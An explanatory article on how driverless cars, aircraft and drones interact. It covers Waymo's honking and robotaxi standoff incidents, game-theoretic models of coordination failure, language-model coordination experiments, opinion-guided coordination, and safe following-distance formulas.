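# How learned vehicles interact in shared airspace and on roads, and how to define safe interaction

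## What happens when driverless vehicles meet one another?

Driverless vehicles are cars, aircraft and drones that choose their own movements without a person at the controls. For most of their history, almost every other vehicle they met had a human driver or pilot. Companies in the United States and China now run hundreds of robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) in individual cities, and these cars regularly meet one another. Each vehicle follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into its next action and is often a trained neural network. When several vehicles share a street or airspace, what happens depends on all their policies, so testing one vehicle alone cannot show what the group will do.

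### Honking in a San Francisco parking lot

In the summer of 2024, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, parked cars between rides in a lot at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco, next to several apartment buildings. According to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*, the cars started honking at one another on 28 July, at night and in the early morning, loudly enough to wake residents. One resident, the software engineer Sophia Tung, streamed video of the lot round the clock from two cameras, so the public record of what the cars did is unusually full.

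The honking came from a feature that sounds the horn when another car gets too close while reversing, according to Waymo's statement in Gizmodo's *Waymo’s Robotaxi Update Causes Late Night Robo-Honking in San Francisco*. This is sensible on a street, where a person backing out of a driveway may not have looked and will brake when they hear the horn. Vishay Nihalani, Waymo's director of product and operations, said on Tung's livestream that honking reduces collisions with distracted drivers. Waymo said that the feature had worked well in the city, but that it had not expected the horns to sound so often in its own lots.

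The reasoning for honking at a reversing car fails in a parking lot full of driverless cars. Cars there reverse constantly to get in and out of spaces, and they do it close to other cars. The reversing car has no driver to warn, and its sensors already cover the full circle around it. NBC Bay Area's *San Francisco residents speak out as Waymo works to stop honking issues* reports Waymo's explanation that each car did not recognise the one beside it as another Waymo and honked as it would have at a human driver.

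Waymo announced a repair on Tuesday 13 August, but the honking resumed that night. Newser's *Waymo Says It's Stopped the Overnight Honking* (2024) reports the company's explanation that the repair had quietened the lot but led to a jam on the street. In The Verge's *Waymo’s robotaxi depot is still honking its San Francisco neighbors awake*, Tung describes how several cars missed the entrance, drove into a cul-de-sac next to her building, backed up there and began to honk. Waymo closed the cul-de-sac to its cars and installed a second fix, and a couple of quiet days followed. Early one morning that weekend, enough cars returned at once to form a queue in the road. One of them reversed towards the cars behind it. The next car honked and backed away, which set off the car behind that one, and so on down the line.

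The Verge inferred that the restrictions on honking applied inside the lot but not on the roadway. Waymo has not published what it changed, so this is unconfirmed, but it fits the sequence of events well. If it is right, the first fix stopped the honking in the lot but left the rule unchanged, so cars could still honk wherever enough Waymos bunched up. On the following Monday, Nihalani told Tung's viewers that every car now had an update to stop Waymos honking at each other, according to Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore*. The honking, the rule and the company's explanation are all on record, but the reason the queueing cars backed away, rather than just honking and staying put, is not.

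The queue illustrates most of the terms safety researchers need. The controlled vehicle is the one whose policy is being designed or assessed, such as a car in the middle of the queue (the literature often writes "ego" for a car and "ownship" for an aircraft). A neighbour is any other road or airspace user near enough to affect the controlled vehicle or be affected by it. The controlled vehicle's action set is the set of actions it can take within its physical limits. The car in the queue can wait, honk or reverse, but it cannot go forward through the car ahead. Joint behaviour is what all the vehicles do together. It is emergent when nobody could predict it by examining each policy separately, as in the reversing queue. In a queue of human drivers, a Waymo would have honked once and the driver in front would have stopped.

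Waymo has not said whether engineers wrote the honking rule by hand or a network learned it, but a hand-written rule would have produced the same chain of events.

### Standoffs on narrow streets

Later encounters have disrupted traffic more, but they offer much less evidence about what caused them. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to Waymo's statement in KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, two of the cars made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn, and the cars were empty. A third Waymo came down the hill from the other direction and stopped, and residents could not drive out. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) describes a video of a Waymo employee arriving to deal with the blockage.

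The contact and the blockage are documented, but the approach is not, because the videos begin after the contact and Waymo gave no cause. Both cars may have been moving and adjusting to each other, which would make this a failure of interaction. But one car may equally have misjudged its turn and touched a stationary car, as it would have touched a delivery van in the same spot. The third car's behavior does little to settle which happened, since any driver stops at a blocked street.

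In early November 2026, a Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, was boxed in between two Waymos in Austin, Texas. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relates the account of Chase Dowling, a passenger in the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that one Waymo turned right at the light into the wrong lane and ended up nose to nose with the Cybercab, while a second Waymo came up behind. Dowling's photographs show the Cybercab between the two Waymos, but the only evidence for the wrong-lane turn is Dowling's word, and neither company has given an explanation. If the account is accurate, one car made a mistake and two cars then had nowhere to go. That is a fault in a single policy, and it should not count as emergent behaviour merely because three robotaxis were involved.

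A standoff in the same city about a week earlier comes closer to real interaction. A Zoox (Amazon's robotaxi), a Waymo and a Cybercab met on a narrow street with cars parked along both sides, according to a Chinese news report, *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (凤凰网, 2026). The person who filmed them said that the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up to make room, came forward and backed up again, but the jam didn't clear. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026), which also posted the video, remarks that cars trained to cope with erratic human drivers now have to cope with robotaxis, which are erratic in a different way.

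If the filmer's account is accurate, each car was responding to the others, but their responses conflicted. They lacked a convention, which is one of several equally workable ways to share space and works only if everyone follows the same one. When two cars block each other, either can back up, and it hardly matters which, provided both settle on the same answer. According to the Chinese report, human drivers manage this with a glance or a wave, but the three companies' cars had no means of communicating with each other. Identical cars can also lock up, when each makes the same choice at the same moment, but these were three separate designs. The evidence is still only a social-media clip and a bystander's description, and no company has released a log showing what any of the cars predicted the others would do.

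Physical contact does not prove interaction either. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes how two Waymos collided in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 when an oncoming vehicle, travelling at speed, struck one that was stopped and pushed it into the other. Neither Waymo's policy had responded to the other's.

### Many cars, one cause

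The largest disruptions so far have involved dozens of cars or more, and most were different in kind from the honking queue. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymos stopped at junctions, some in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five had crowded the intersection outside his apartment and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them.

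By Waymo's own account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. A document on file with the Oregon Legislature says that the car's software contacts a human agent, who can look through the car's cameras and supply information, while the software keeps control of the vehicle. Requests are usually few. That Saturday the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

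This is common cause, in which many vehicles with the same software meet the same condition and stop for the same reason. One way to tell it from interaction is to imagine the car in the same place with a competent human driver in every other vehicle. The honking chain would not have happened, but a Waymo at a dark signal would still have sent its request. The test does not separate the two perfectly, because each request lengthened the other cars' wait for human attention. But that effect came from the queue at Waymo's support centre, not from how the cars reacted to one another on the street. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that it looked like an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once, and that it should have suspended service earlier.

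A clearer example followed in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, stopped in the road. The Express Tribune's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police initially blamed a "system failure" and cites local reports that some passengers sat inside for nearly two hours. The cars stopped all over the city, some in the middle lanes of ring roads, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Cars kilometres apart cannot have been reacting to each other, so the stoppages almost certainly had a common cause. A Chinese commentary that July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop on the spot. It gives no source for this,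 but FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) offers some support, reporting that customer service told a passenger there was a "network fault". It adds that by September, a month after the cars had returned to some outer districts, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong.

Smaller stoppages of the same type have become fairly common. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymos ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. In November, *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) described 23 Waymos held up behind one van on Brannan Street. The van had apparently parked in its lane, and a double solid line kept the Waymos from going around it. All 23 cars followed the same rule, and any of them would have waited there even if it had been alone.

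Failures with a common cause need different remedies from failures that arise between cars. After the power cut, Waymo gave its cars more information about regional outages so that they would need to request remote assistance less often. According to the July commentary, China's draft national safety standard would require a car to handle a lost connection or failed remote assistance with its own on-board systems. Both measures are reasonable responses to a common cause, but they would not have helped on the narrow street in Austin, where each car needed to predict better what the other two would do.

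### The layers that keep vehicles apart

Hardly anyone was hurt in the standoffs and stoppages, partly because no vehicle relies on its policy alone. On roads the first layer is traffic law, which assigns lanes and right of way before any two vehicles meet. The second is planning, in which the car predicts where nearby vehicles will be over the next several seconds and chooses a path that stays clear of them. The last is emergency braking, for when planning has failed or another vehicle has done something unexpected. In the October standoff the law was little help and the cars could not plan a way through, but they still did not collide. A car can nearly always stop, which usually prevents a crash but does not get traffic moving again.

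Aviation prevents collisions in three layers, ordered by how far ahead they act. Advance planning sets routes, altitudes and departure times so that few aircraft come near each other. Separation works in flight, minutes ahead. Air traffic controllers using radar typically keep aircraft three or five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and they look for conflicts. A conflict is a predicted breach of the minimum distance between two vehicles if neither changes course. A manoeuvre that resolves one conflict may carry the aircraft towards a third aircraft and create a secondary conflict, which exists only because of that manoeuvre. Collision avoidance is the last resort. On airliners, a system called TCAS II tells the pilots to climb or descend when a collision may be about half a minute away or less, and the two aircraft's units coordinate by radio so that one crew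 climbs while the other descends. Safety studies usually measure how well this layer works by counting near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. An aeroplane cannot stay safe by stopping and waiting, as every car in Austin did.

The last layer can also do harm. An unnecessary climb may take an aircraft into the path of another that would have passed safely, and a car that brakes hard for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Engineers use the term "induced risk" for the danger an avoidance system creates in encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The safety filter, a checked component that overrides a policy's action when it would break a safety condition, raises the same concern. Designers of learned systems like safety filters because a small filter is far easier to check than a large network.

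### What is in service now

Robotaxis with learned policies already meet each other on public roads. Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and Baidu's service had reached 28 cities worldwide by the second quarter. In Austin, the only city where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all carry passengers, Waymo runs about 250 cars. Tesla opened the Cybercab to the public there in September, and by late October it had registered more than 1,000 robotaxis across Texas. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Tesla's cars drove more miles than Waymo's in Austin for one week that month, while Waymo covered seven times as many miles nationally. Most encounters between robotaxis happen on city streets, especially since November 2026, when Waymo temporarily restricted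 its freeway driving after a California ban, as Digital Journal's *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban* (2026) reported.

Neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes enough for an outsider to tell which behaviours its cars learned from data and which engineers programmed, as the honking showed. Waymo uses trained networks to perceive the scene, predict what nearby road users will do and plan a path, with further checks on the result. Tesla describes a network that turns camera images more or less directly into driving commands. In the emergency braking systems of ordinary cars, trained networks often recognise the obstacle, and engineers set the thresholds for braking.

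The equipment that prevents collisions between airliners is older in design and easier to inspect. Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II by hand, but a computer produced the logic of its intended successor, ACAS X, by optimisation. The designers specified a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a penalty for each bad outcome. The computer then worked backwards from the moment of closest approach to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in every situation. It stored the results in a large table of numbers, which the equipment uses in flight. Standards bodies have approved versions for airliners and for drones. ACAS X does not learn from flight experience, but because nobody wrote its individual decisions, its designers have to use simulations to find out how it behaves in a group, much as they would with a neural network.

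Learned separation uses a trained policy, instead of an air traffic controller, to keep aircraft apart by planning minutes ahead. It is still mostly research, nearly all of it done in simulators. Researchers often use self-play, in which a policy is trained against copies of itself. Cross-play, which tests separately trained policies together, is closer to what happened on the narrow street in Austin.

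## Why can vehicles that are safe alone fail together?

Researchers usually model several vehicles sharing a street as a Markov game. The game has a set of vehicles, a set of states (each recording where everything is and how it is moving), a set of actions for each vehicle, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. For two vehicles, this rule is P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), the probability that the next state is s′ if the current state is s and the vehicles take actions a₁ and a₂. Each vehicle also has a reward function, which might add points for arriving and subtract them for a collision or a delay. A good policy collects a high total reward over time.

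Because a₂ appears in that rule, the score of the first vehicle's policy depends on which vehicles are around it. A car that drives through every narrow gap without slowing does very well if everyone else gives way, but it crashes when it meets a copy of itself.

### A test for emergence

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, turn this observation into a formal test. Let F be a specification, meaning a requirement that a system either meets or fails, such as "no vehicle collides and every vehicle arrives". Write π₁ for the first vehicle's policy, π₂ for the second's, and π for all the policies running together. The system has an emergent property when

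F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ F(π₂) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so the right-hand side is true only if every policy meets the specification individually. The dangerous case is when every vehicle passes alone but the group fails. The inequality also covers the reverse case, in which a vehicle fails alone but the group passes. For example, a car that cannot find its own way out of a car park can get out by following the car in front.

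A failure can count as emergent under this test even if it is easy to predict. An engineer comparing the programs of two cars that never slow down would see at once that they will collide at a gap, but the collision is still emergent because neither program fails when the engineer examines it separately. The formula also doesn't define "alone". Waymo's horn rule worked well among human drivers and failed among other Waymos, so anyone applying the test has to specify what surroundings each policy faced when it passed.

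Altmann and colleagues trace the mismatch to two approximations. First, the designer has a goal for the whole system but must give each vehicle its own goal, because each vehicle sees only part of the scene and controls only itself. Second, as in all machine learning, training produces a policy that meets this individual goal most of the time but not always. The first approximation can make the group fail even if every vehicle meets its own goal perfectly.

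### The doorway and the coins

The same researchers built two small grid worlds in which this happens. In one, two agents start in adjoining rooms connected by a doorway one cell wide, and each has a target in the other's room. An agent loses one point per step and gains 50 for reaching its target, so the shortest path is best. The agents start equally far from the doorway, so when both take the shortest path, they reach it together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps. Either would have reached its target if the other had not been there.

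The jam occurred both with agents that planned an efficient route from a map and with agents that had learned by trial and error. In both cases, the researchers prepared each agent without regard to the other and then put the two together, as a factory might combine robots from different vendors.

In the other world, two agents work together to collect coins as quickly as possible. One starts equally far from the top-left and bottom-right coins. If it heads for the bottom-right coin, the other agent, which is closer, gets there first and then reaches every later coin first too. Nothing dangerous happens, but the trailing agent never collects a coin. In the researchers' example, the pair needed 20 steps, which is the length of the leading agent's route.

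The problem with the coins was fairly easy to fix. For the planners, the researchers adjusted the penalty for movement so that it was slightly lower for reaching one of the two equally distant coins. For the learners, they added a penalty to the distance of any path that ran through the other agent. They tested 20 random layouts, 15 of which produced chasing, and found that the changes cut the average number of steps by at least four.

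The doorway scenario needed more artificial changes. For the planners, the researchers warped the cost map until the two agents' best routes differed in length, and both agents then reached their targets in 16.8 steps on average. For the learners, they added an extra target that sent one agent on a two-step detour, which brought the total to 13 steps. Training with the extra target converged in only six of ten runs.

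All of these repairs work by making the two agents differ. The researchers could see the whole map and chose the difference themselves, which two strangers meeting in a street cannot do. The experiments are also limited because the learners' original observations did not include the other agent. Seeing each other would not necessarily have been enough, since two cars can fail even with a perfect view of each other.

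### Two cars at a one-lane gap

Suppose two cars approach a gap from opposite ends, and only one can pass at a time. Both must decide at the same moment whether to go or yield. The table gives the payoffs for one car, which are the same for the other.

| | The other car goes | The other car yields |
|---|---|---|
| **This car goes** | −20 (crash) | 4 (passes first) |
| **This car yields** | 2 (passes second) | 0 (both wait) |

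In each of the two good outcomes, one car goes first and the other yields. Both outcomes are stable because neither car can gain by changing its action alone. The car that goes would see its payoff fall from 4 to 0 if it yielded instead, and the car that yields would see its payoff fall from 2 to −20 if it went. Game theorists call such a pair of actions a Nash equilibrium. "The northbound car goes first" and "the southbound car goes first" would therefore both work as conventions, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either.

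Now suppose that the cars have no such convention and run identical, deterministic software, which always responds to the same observation with the same action. If the scene is symmetrical, each car observes a gap ahead and a car like itself on the far side, so both choose the same action. They either both go and crash, or both yield and stall. To pass, they must act differently, but no deterministic program can produce different actions from the same observation.

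An obvious solution is for each car to choose at random, going with probability p. If the other car does this, going is worth −20p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 24p on average, and yielding is worth 2p. At a symmetric equilibrium the two values must be equal, because otherwise a car would do better by always choosing the more valuable action. Setting 4 − 24p = 2p gives p = 2/13, or about 15.4%.

Only 26.0% of encounters end well, with one car passing while the other waits. Both cars go with probability (2/13)², so 2.4% of encounters end in a crash, and both yield with probability (11/13)², so 71.6% end in a stall. Each car's average payoff is 4/13, or about 0.31, whereas even the car that gives way under a convention gets 2. Selfishness is not the main problem, because if the cars instead chose the shared probability of going that maximised their joint payoff, 3/26, the average would rise only to 0.35.

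Stalled cars can try again. If they repeat the same gamble until the stall ends, one encounter in twelve results in a crash. Cars that accounted for later attempts would take fewer risks, but even with no penalty for waiting, the equilibrium crash rate would be one in 23. Raising the crash penalty from 20 to 200 doesn't help much either, because single-round crashes fall to 0.04% but stalls rise to 96.2%. The numbers in this game are invented, and real cars can brake partway through, but the tendency for caution to turn crashes into stalls matches the standoffs in San Francisco and Austin.

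### Incompatible choices and identical choices

*Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways such encounters go wrong. In its example, two robots start between two charging bays that can each serve one robot at a time. Different robots may commit to incompatible plans and both head for the left bay. If the robots are identical and their positions are symmetrical, they may be unable to commit to different plans.

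The one-lane gap can produce either failure. Suppose one company programs its cars so that the northbound car goes first, while another programs its cars so that the southbound car does. Within each fleet, every encounter succeeds, and a car that travels equally often in both directions averages 3 points. But every encounter between the two fleets fails. If the first company's car is heading north and the second company's is heading south, both go and they crash. If the directions are reversed, both yield and they stall. The average payoff in these mixed encounters falls to −10.

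Only cross-play between the two companies' cars would reveal this problem, even if each company tested enormous numbers of its own cars together. By contrast, failure to break symmetry can appear in tests with two copies of the same car, if some of the scenes are symmetrical enough.

The remedies differ too. A single agreed convention solves both problems if both cars can apply it to the scene and get the same answer. Randomness can separate two identical cars, though it causes the crashes and stalls described above, but it doesn't help two fleets with firm and opposite rules. Giving one car a fixed priority stops working if every manufacturer copies the idea, because two cars that both claim priority are still in conflict.

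### Learning while the neighbour learns

Engineers may hope that training will find a convention without anyone writing it down. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error, making actions that led to high rewards more likely. One such method, Q-learning, is proven to find the best policy for any finite problem with a single learner in a fixed world, if it has unlimited time and explores enough.

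That guarantee requires the world to respond to actions in the same way throughout training. In a Markov game, what the first car experiences is an average over what the second car might do:

P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) × P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), summed over every action a₂

The sum includes the second car's policy, π₂, so each time the second car learns something, the first car's environment changes and some of what the first car has learned becomes out of date. The first car's learning affects the second car in the same way. Researchers call this non-stationarity, and it is the main reason training is unstable when every vehicle is learning at once.

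In the gap example, going is the better choice for a car only if its neighbour goes less than 2/13 of the time. Suppose both cars currently yield. Each learns that going would earn 4 instead of 0, so both switch, and they crash. Each then learns that yielding would earn 2 instead of −20, so both switch back. If they keep adjusting in step, they never settle, because each car is correctly responding to what the other was doing a moment ago.

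Real learning algorithms usually adjust gradually, which makes small chance differences matter a great deal. Suppose one car goes 20% of the time and the other 10%. Because its neighbour is more cautious, the bolder car gets an average of 1.6 from going and only 0.2 from yielding, so it starts to go more often. The more cautious car gets −0.8 from going and 0.4 from yielding, so it starts to go less often. The difference grows until one car always goes and the other always yields.

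In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) placed two simulated agents on the edges of a 64 × 64 grid. Each agent received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every step. The agents approached head-on in one version and crossed paths at right angles in the other. Both versions were symmetrical, and the researchers expected the agents to share the effort of avoiding each other. Instead, one agent learned to drive straight to its target, while the other learned to step aside in the head-on version and to wait in the crossing version.

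The agent that happened to find its reward first became the aggressive one. It began refining a straight path while the other was still searching, so the other had to learn a route around a neighbour that did not give way. Reddi and Vinnicombe compare the result to the hawk–dove game from biology, in which an aggressive animal does well against a timid one but two aggressive animals injure each other. They do not report how many training runs they made, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does.

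The split works for the pair that trained together, but it would be much less useful between agents that trained separately. If the aggressive agents from two training runs met, both would drive straight ahead. Reddi and Vinnicombe did not test such a pairing, but the payoffs they describe imply that it would end in a collision.

Learning together also makes it harder for vehicles to learn from mistakes. After a collision, neither vehicle can easily determine whether its own action or the other's was the cause. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists this problem, known as credit assignment, among the causes of failure in groups whose members share a goal. A car may learn to avoid a sensible manoeuvre because another vehicle made an error at the same time.

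### What happens when strangers meet

Hammond and colleagues also ran a small driving experiment with two policies that had incompatible conventions. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, by then an old OpenAI language model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. A separate model described each road scene in words, and the two copies then chose their actions. The trained copies failed to clear a path for the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations (77.5%). Two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40 (5%).

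The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but the researchers created the conflict deliberately. The experiment shows that two policies can each follow a sensible rule and together obstruct an ambulance, but it does not measure how often separately developed policies will have conflicting rules by accident.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, come closer to answering that question. They gave five language models from late 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast) a written description of a game and asked each to write a program that could play either side. They told each model that its program would have to play with programs written independently, perhaps by other models. No model trained on the games beforehand, so any conventions in its program were ones it already knew or made up.

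One of the games, the narrow tunnel, resembles the one-lane gap. Two players start at opposite ends of a row of five tiles and must swap places. On each turn, both players choose at the same time to move left, move right or stay. The middle tile has room for only one player, so the game blocks any move that would put them both on it or make them swap through it. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if it took 20 turns or more.

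| How the researchers paired the programs in the tunnel | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| The two halves of one program | 7% |
| Two programs by the same model | 20% |
| Programs by different models | 17% |

A program that plays with itself can have the left-hand player go first. If it is paired with a program that has the right-hand player go first, the two collide or wait for each other. Claude Opus 4.5's programs never failed when playing with themselves, but failed in 67% of attempts with another program by the same model. That figure comes from only three pairings, and the averages in the table have standard errors of six, nine and four percentage points. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast had no failures in same-model pairings. The tunnel results suggest a cross-play gap but don't measure it well.

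The gap is clearer in a signalling game from the same study. One player sees either a cat or a dog and can switch on a light to signal which it is to the other player, who has to guess. Using the light loses no points, but the players have never agreed what it means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Instead of relying on the light, the first player can give up 5 points to remove the wall between them, which guarantees a total of 5 points. Programs never failed when the same program played both roles, but failure rates were 37% between different programs by the same model and 51% between programs by different models. In one exchange, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning treated "light on" as the natural signal for the cat, while GPT-5.2's treated it as the natural signal for the dog.

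Using the same model on both sides does not solve the problem. Hayler and colleagues also had models play directly, choosing one action at a time instead of writing a program. When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of games, down from about 75%. In the rest, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the light gave its partner no information. Newer models were not reliably better. With high reasoning effort, Claude Opus 5 removed the wall 74% of the time, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so only 11% of the time.

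Direct play worked much better in the tunnel. Grok 4.1 Fast never failed there with a copy of itself, and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games. This may be because a model that chooses one move at a time can try something else when a move is blocked, while a program can react only in ways that its author foresaw. The researchers did not test direct play between different models in the tunnel, so these results do not show how well different models would do together.

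They also gave every model the same short set of principles, instructing it to avoid arbitrary signals and any division of roles that could just as well be reversed. This worked well in the signalling game, where models playing directly consistently took the safe 5 points. In the tunnel, the failure rate between programs by the same model stayed at 20%, while the rate between programs by different models fell from 17% to 11%. The weak effect is unsurprising, because one vehicle has to go first in a tunnel, and choosing which one is the kind of arbitrary decision the models were told to avoid.

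Separately trained cars may clash less often on real streets than these programs did in the games. One car is usually closer to the junction, moving faster, or in the lane with priority, and separately trained policies might all learn to respond to such cues. If so, cross-play failures would be rare in ordinary traffic and concentrated in places without these cues, such as a narrow street with cars parked along both sides. An average over many ordinary scenes could easily miss these failures. This is only a possibility, and testing it would require scenes chosen because they lack such cues.

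### Deciding who goes during the encounter

Qi and colleagues propose a strategy meant to deal with both incompatible and identical choices. A car should keep every acceptable outcome open and choose one only in response to what its neighbour does, as human drivers often seem to do.

Each car keeps a running number, which the researchers call its opinion. At the one-lane gap, a positive opinion would mean "I go" and a negative one "I yield". Write z₁ and z₂ for the two cars' opinions. In the charging-bay example, the first car's opinion changes at the rate

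dz₁/dt = −3z₁ + 3 tanh(3(z₁ − z₂))

and the second car's follows the same equation with the two opinions exchanged. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1. The first term pulls the opinion back towards zero, or indecision. The second pushes it away from the other car's opinion.

Suppose both opinions start near zero, with z₁ slightly higher. Close to zero, tanh(x) is almost equal to x, and subtracting one car's equation from the other's shows that the difference z₁ − z₂ grows at 15 times its own size per unit of time, while the sum of the opinions shrinks to zero. A tiny difference, perhaps from sensor noise, therefore grows rapidly until one opinion is close to +1 and the other close to −1, so two cars with identical software end up in opposite roles. They would stay undecided only if the opinions were exactly tied, and the slightest disturbance would break the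 tie.

The same mechanism works when the other car will not yield. That car's opinion stays positive and pushes the first car's opinion negative, so the first car yields. The cars do not need a radio link, because each estimates the other's opinion from its motion, for example by comparing the other car's velocity with the velocity expected if it were going or waiting.

Qi and colleagues prove that a car using this strategy will reach an acceptable outcome with any "rational" neighbour, even one that runs different software. Here, "rational" means that at each moment the neighbour chooses an action that belongs to at least one acceptable outcome. At the gap, both going and yielding qualify, so a neighbour can be pushy or timid and still be rational.

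The proof also requires that the opinions settle before the cars have to act and, when there is no radio link, that each car's estimate of the other's opinion is accurate enough. The two cars must also work from the same assumptions about which combinations of actions are acceptable, which actions count as going or yielding, and whether their roles should match or differ. These assumptions are still a convention, but a much less demanding one than a rule about who goes first, because two companies could adopt them without agreeing on whose car has priority.

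The main test simulated a narrow passage with a side path where one car could wait. The researchers compared the strategy with two fixed plans, one for each order of passing, and with a rule that gave priority to the car closer to the passage. They ran every pairing 100 times.

| Pairing | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Two cars with the same fixed plan | 100% |
| Two cars with opposite fixed plans | 0% |
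| Fixed plan with the "closer car first" rule | 48–65% |
| Two cars with the "closer car first" rule | 76% |
| Opinion-guided car with any of these, or with another opinion-guided car | 100% |

Two cars that both followed the same sensible rule, letting the closer car go first, still failed in about a quarter of runs. When the distances were nearly equal, noise and delay could lead the cars to different conclusions about which was closer. The opinion-guided cars could make the same misjudgement, but they kept observing each other and had time to correct it.

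The strategy also succeeded in every trial of two other simulated tasks. One was merging from a slip road, tested in 100 trials with neighbours that held a random fixed speed and 100 with neighbours that ran the same strategy with random preferences. In the other, two robot arms sorted cubes across a shared table. The opinion-guided arms succeeded in all 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 when one arm always had priority and 3 of 20 when the arms did not respond to each other. All these results come from simulations, and the neighbours in the driving tests behaved as the theory requires. The guarantee would not cover a neighbour that misreads the scene or uses a different standard for an acceptable outcome.

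The most important restriction is that the theory covers two vehicles choosing between two options. Qi and colleagues simulated ten vehicles driving around a cramped neighbourhood, and all of them arrived without a collision or a deadlock, but the simulation assumed that no vehicle would meet more than one other at a time. The standoff in Austin involved three vehicles. When three meet at a gap, at least two must have opinions with the same sign, because there are only two signs, and the proof does not ensure that those two won't both try to go.

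## How does the outcome depend on what each vehicle can do?

In the one-lane gap, both cars had the same two actions and carried them out perfectly. Real vehicles differ in how soon they react and how hard they can brake, climb or turn. The controlled vehicle can therefore miss one neighbour but hit another with the same manoeuvre.

### The gap behind a braking car

Suppose one car follows another in a single lane and the front car brakes as hard as it can. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) used only school mechanics to calculate how far back the rear car must be to avoid a collision. They worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and based a set of duties between road users on this distance.

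A car that brakes steadily at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. The front car, at speed v_f and with braking b_f, therefore travels v_f²/(2b_f). The rear car starts at speed v_r and does not brake at once. During its reaction time ρ it may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to a, so it covers v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. Only then does it brake, at b_r. The minimum gap is everything the rear car covers minus the front car's stopping distance:

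d = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

If the result is negative, the formula sets the gap to zero.

Two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second reaction time, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 15.3 m while reacting and 80.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 56.3 m, so the gap must be at least 39.1 m. The table changes one number at a time.

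| Change | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 39.1 m |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² | 50.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 5 m/s² | 55.1 m |
| Rear car takes 1.5 seconds to react | 81.8 m |

Better brakes on the front car make the pair less safe unless the rear car drops back. Reaction time matters most. If a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react follows 39.1 m behind, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it at a relative speed of about 18 m/s (66 km/h). To avoid the collision, the front car would have to brake no harder than about 4.5 m/s².

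Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula also misses some collisions. It compares only where the two cars stop. Suppose the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s², with the other numbers unchanged. The rear car would stop in a shorter distance, so the formula gives a gap of zero. But the distance between the cars shrinks while the rear car reacts and keeps shrinking until their speeds match, so the rear car needs a gap of 2.9 m.

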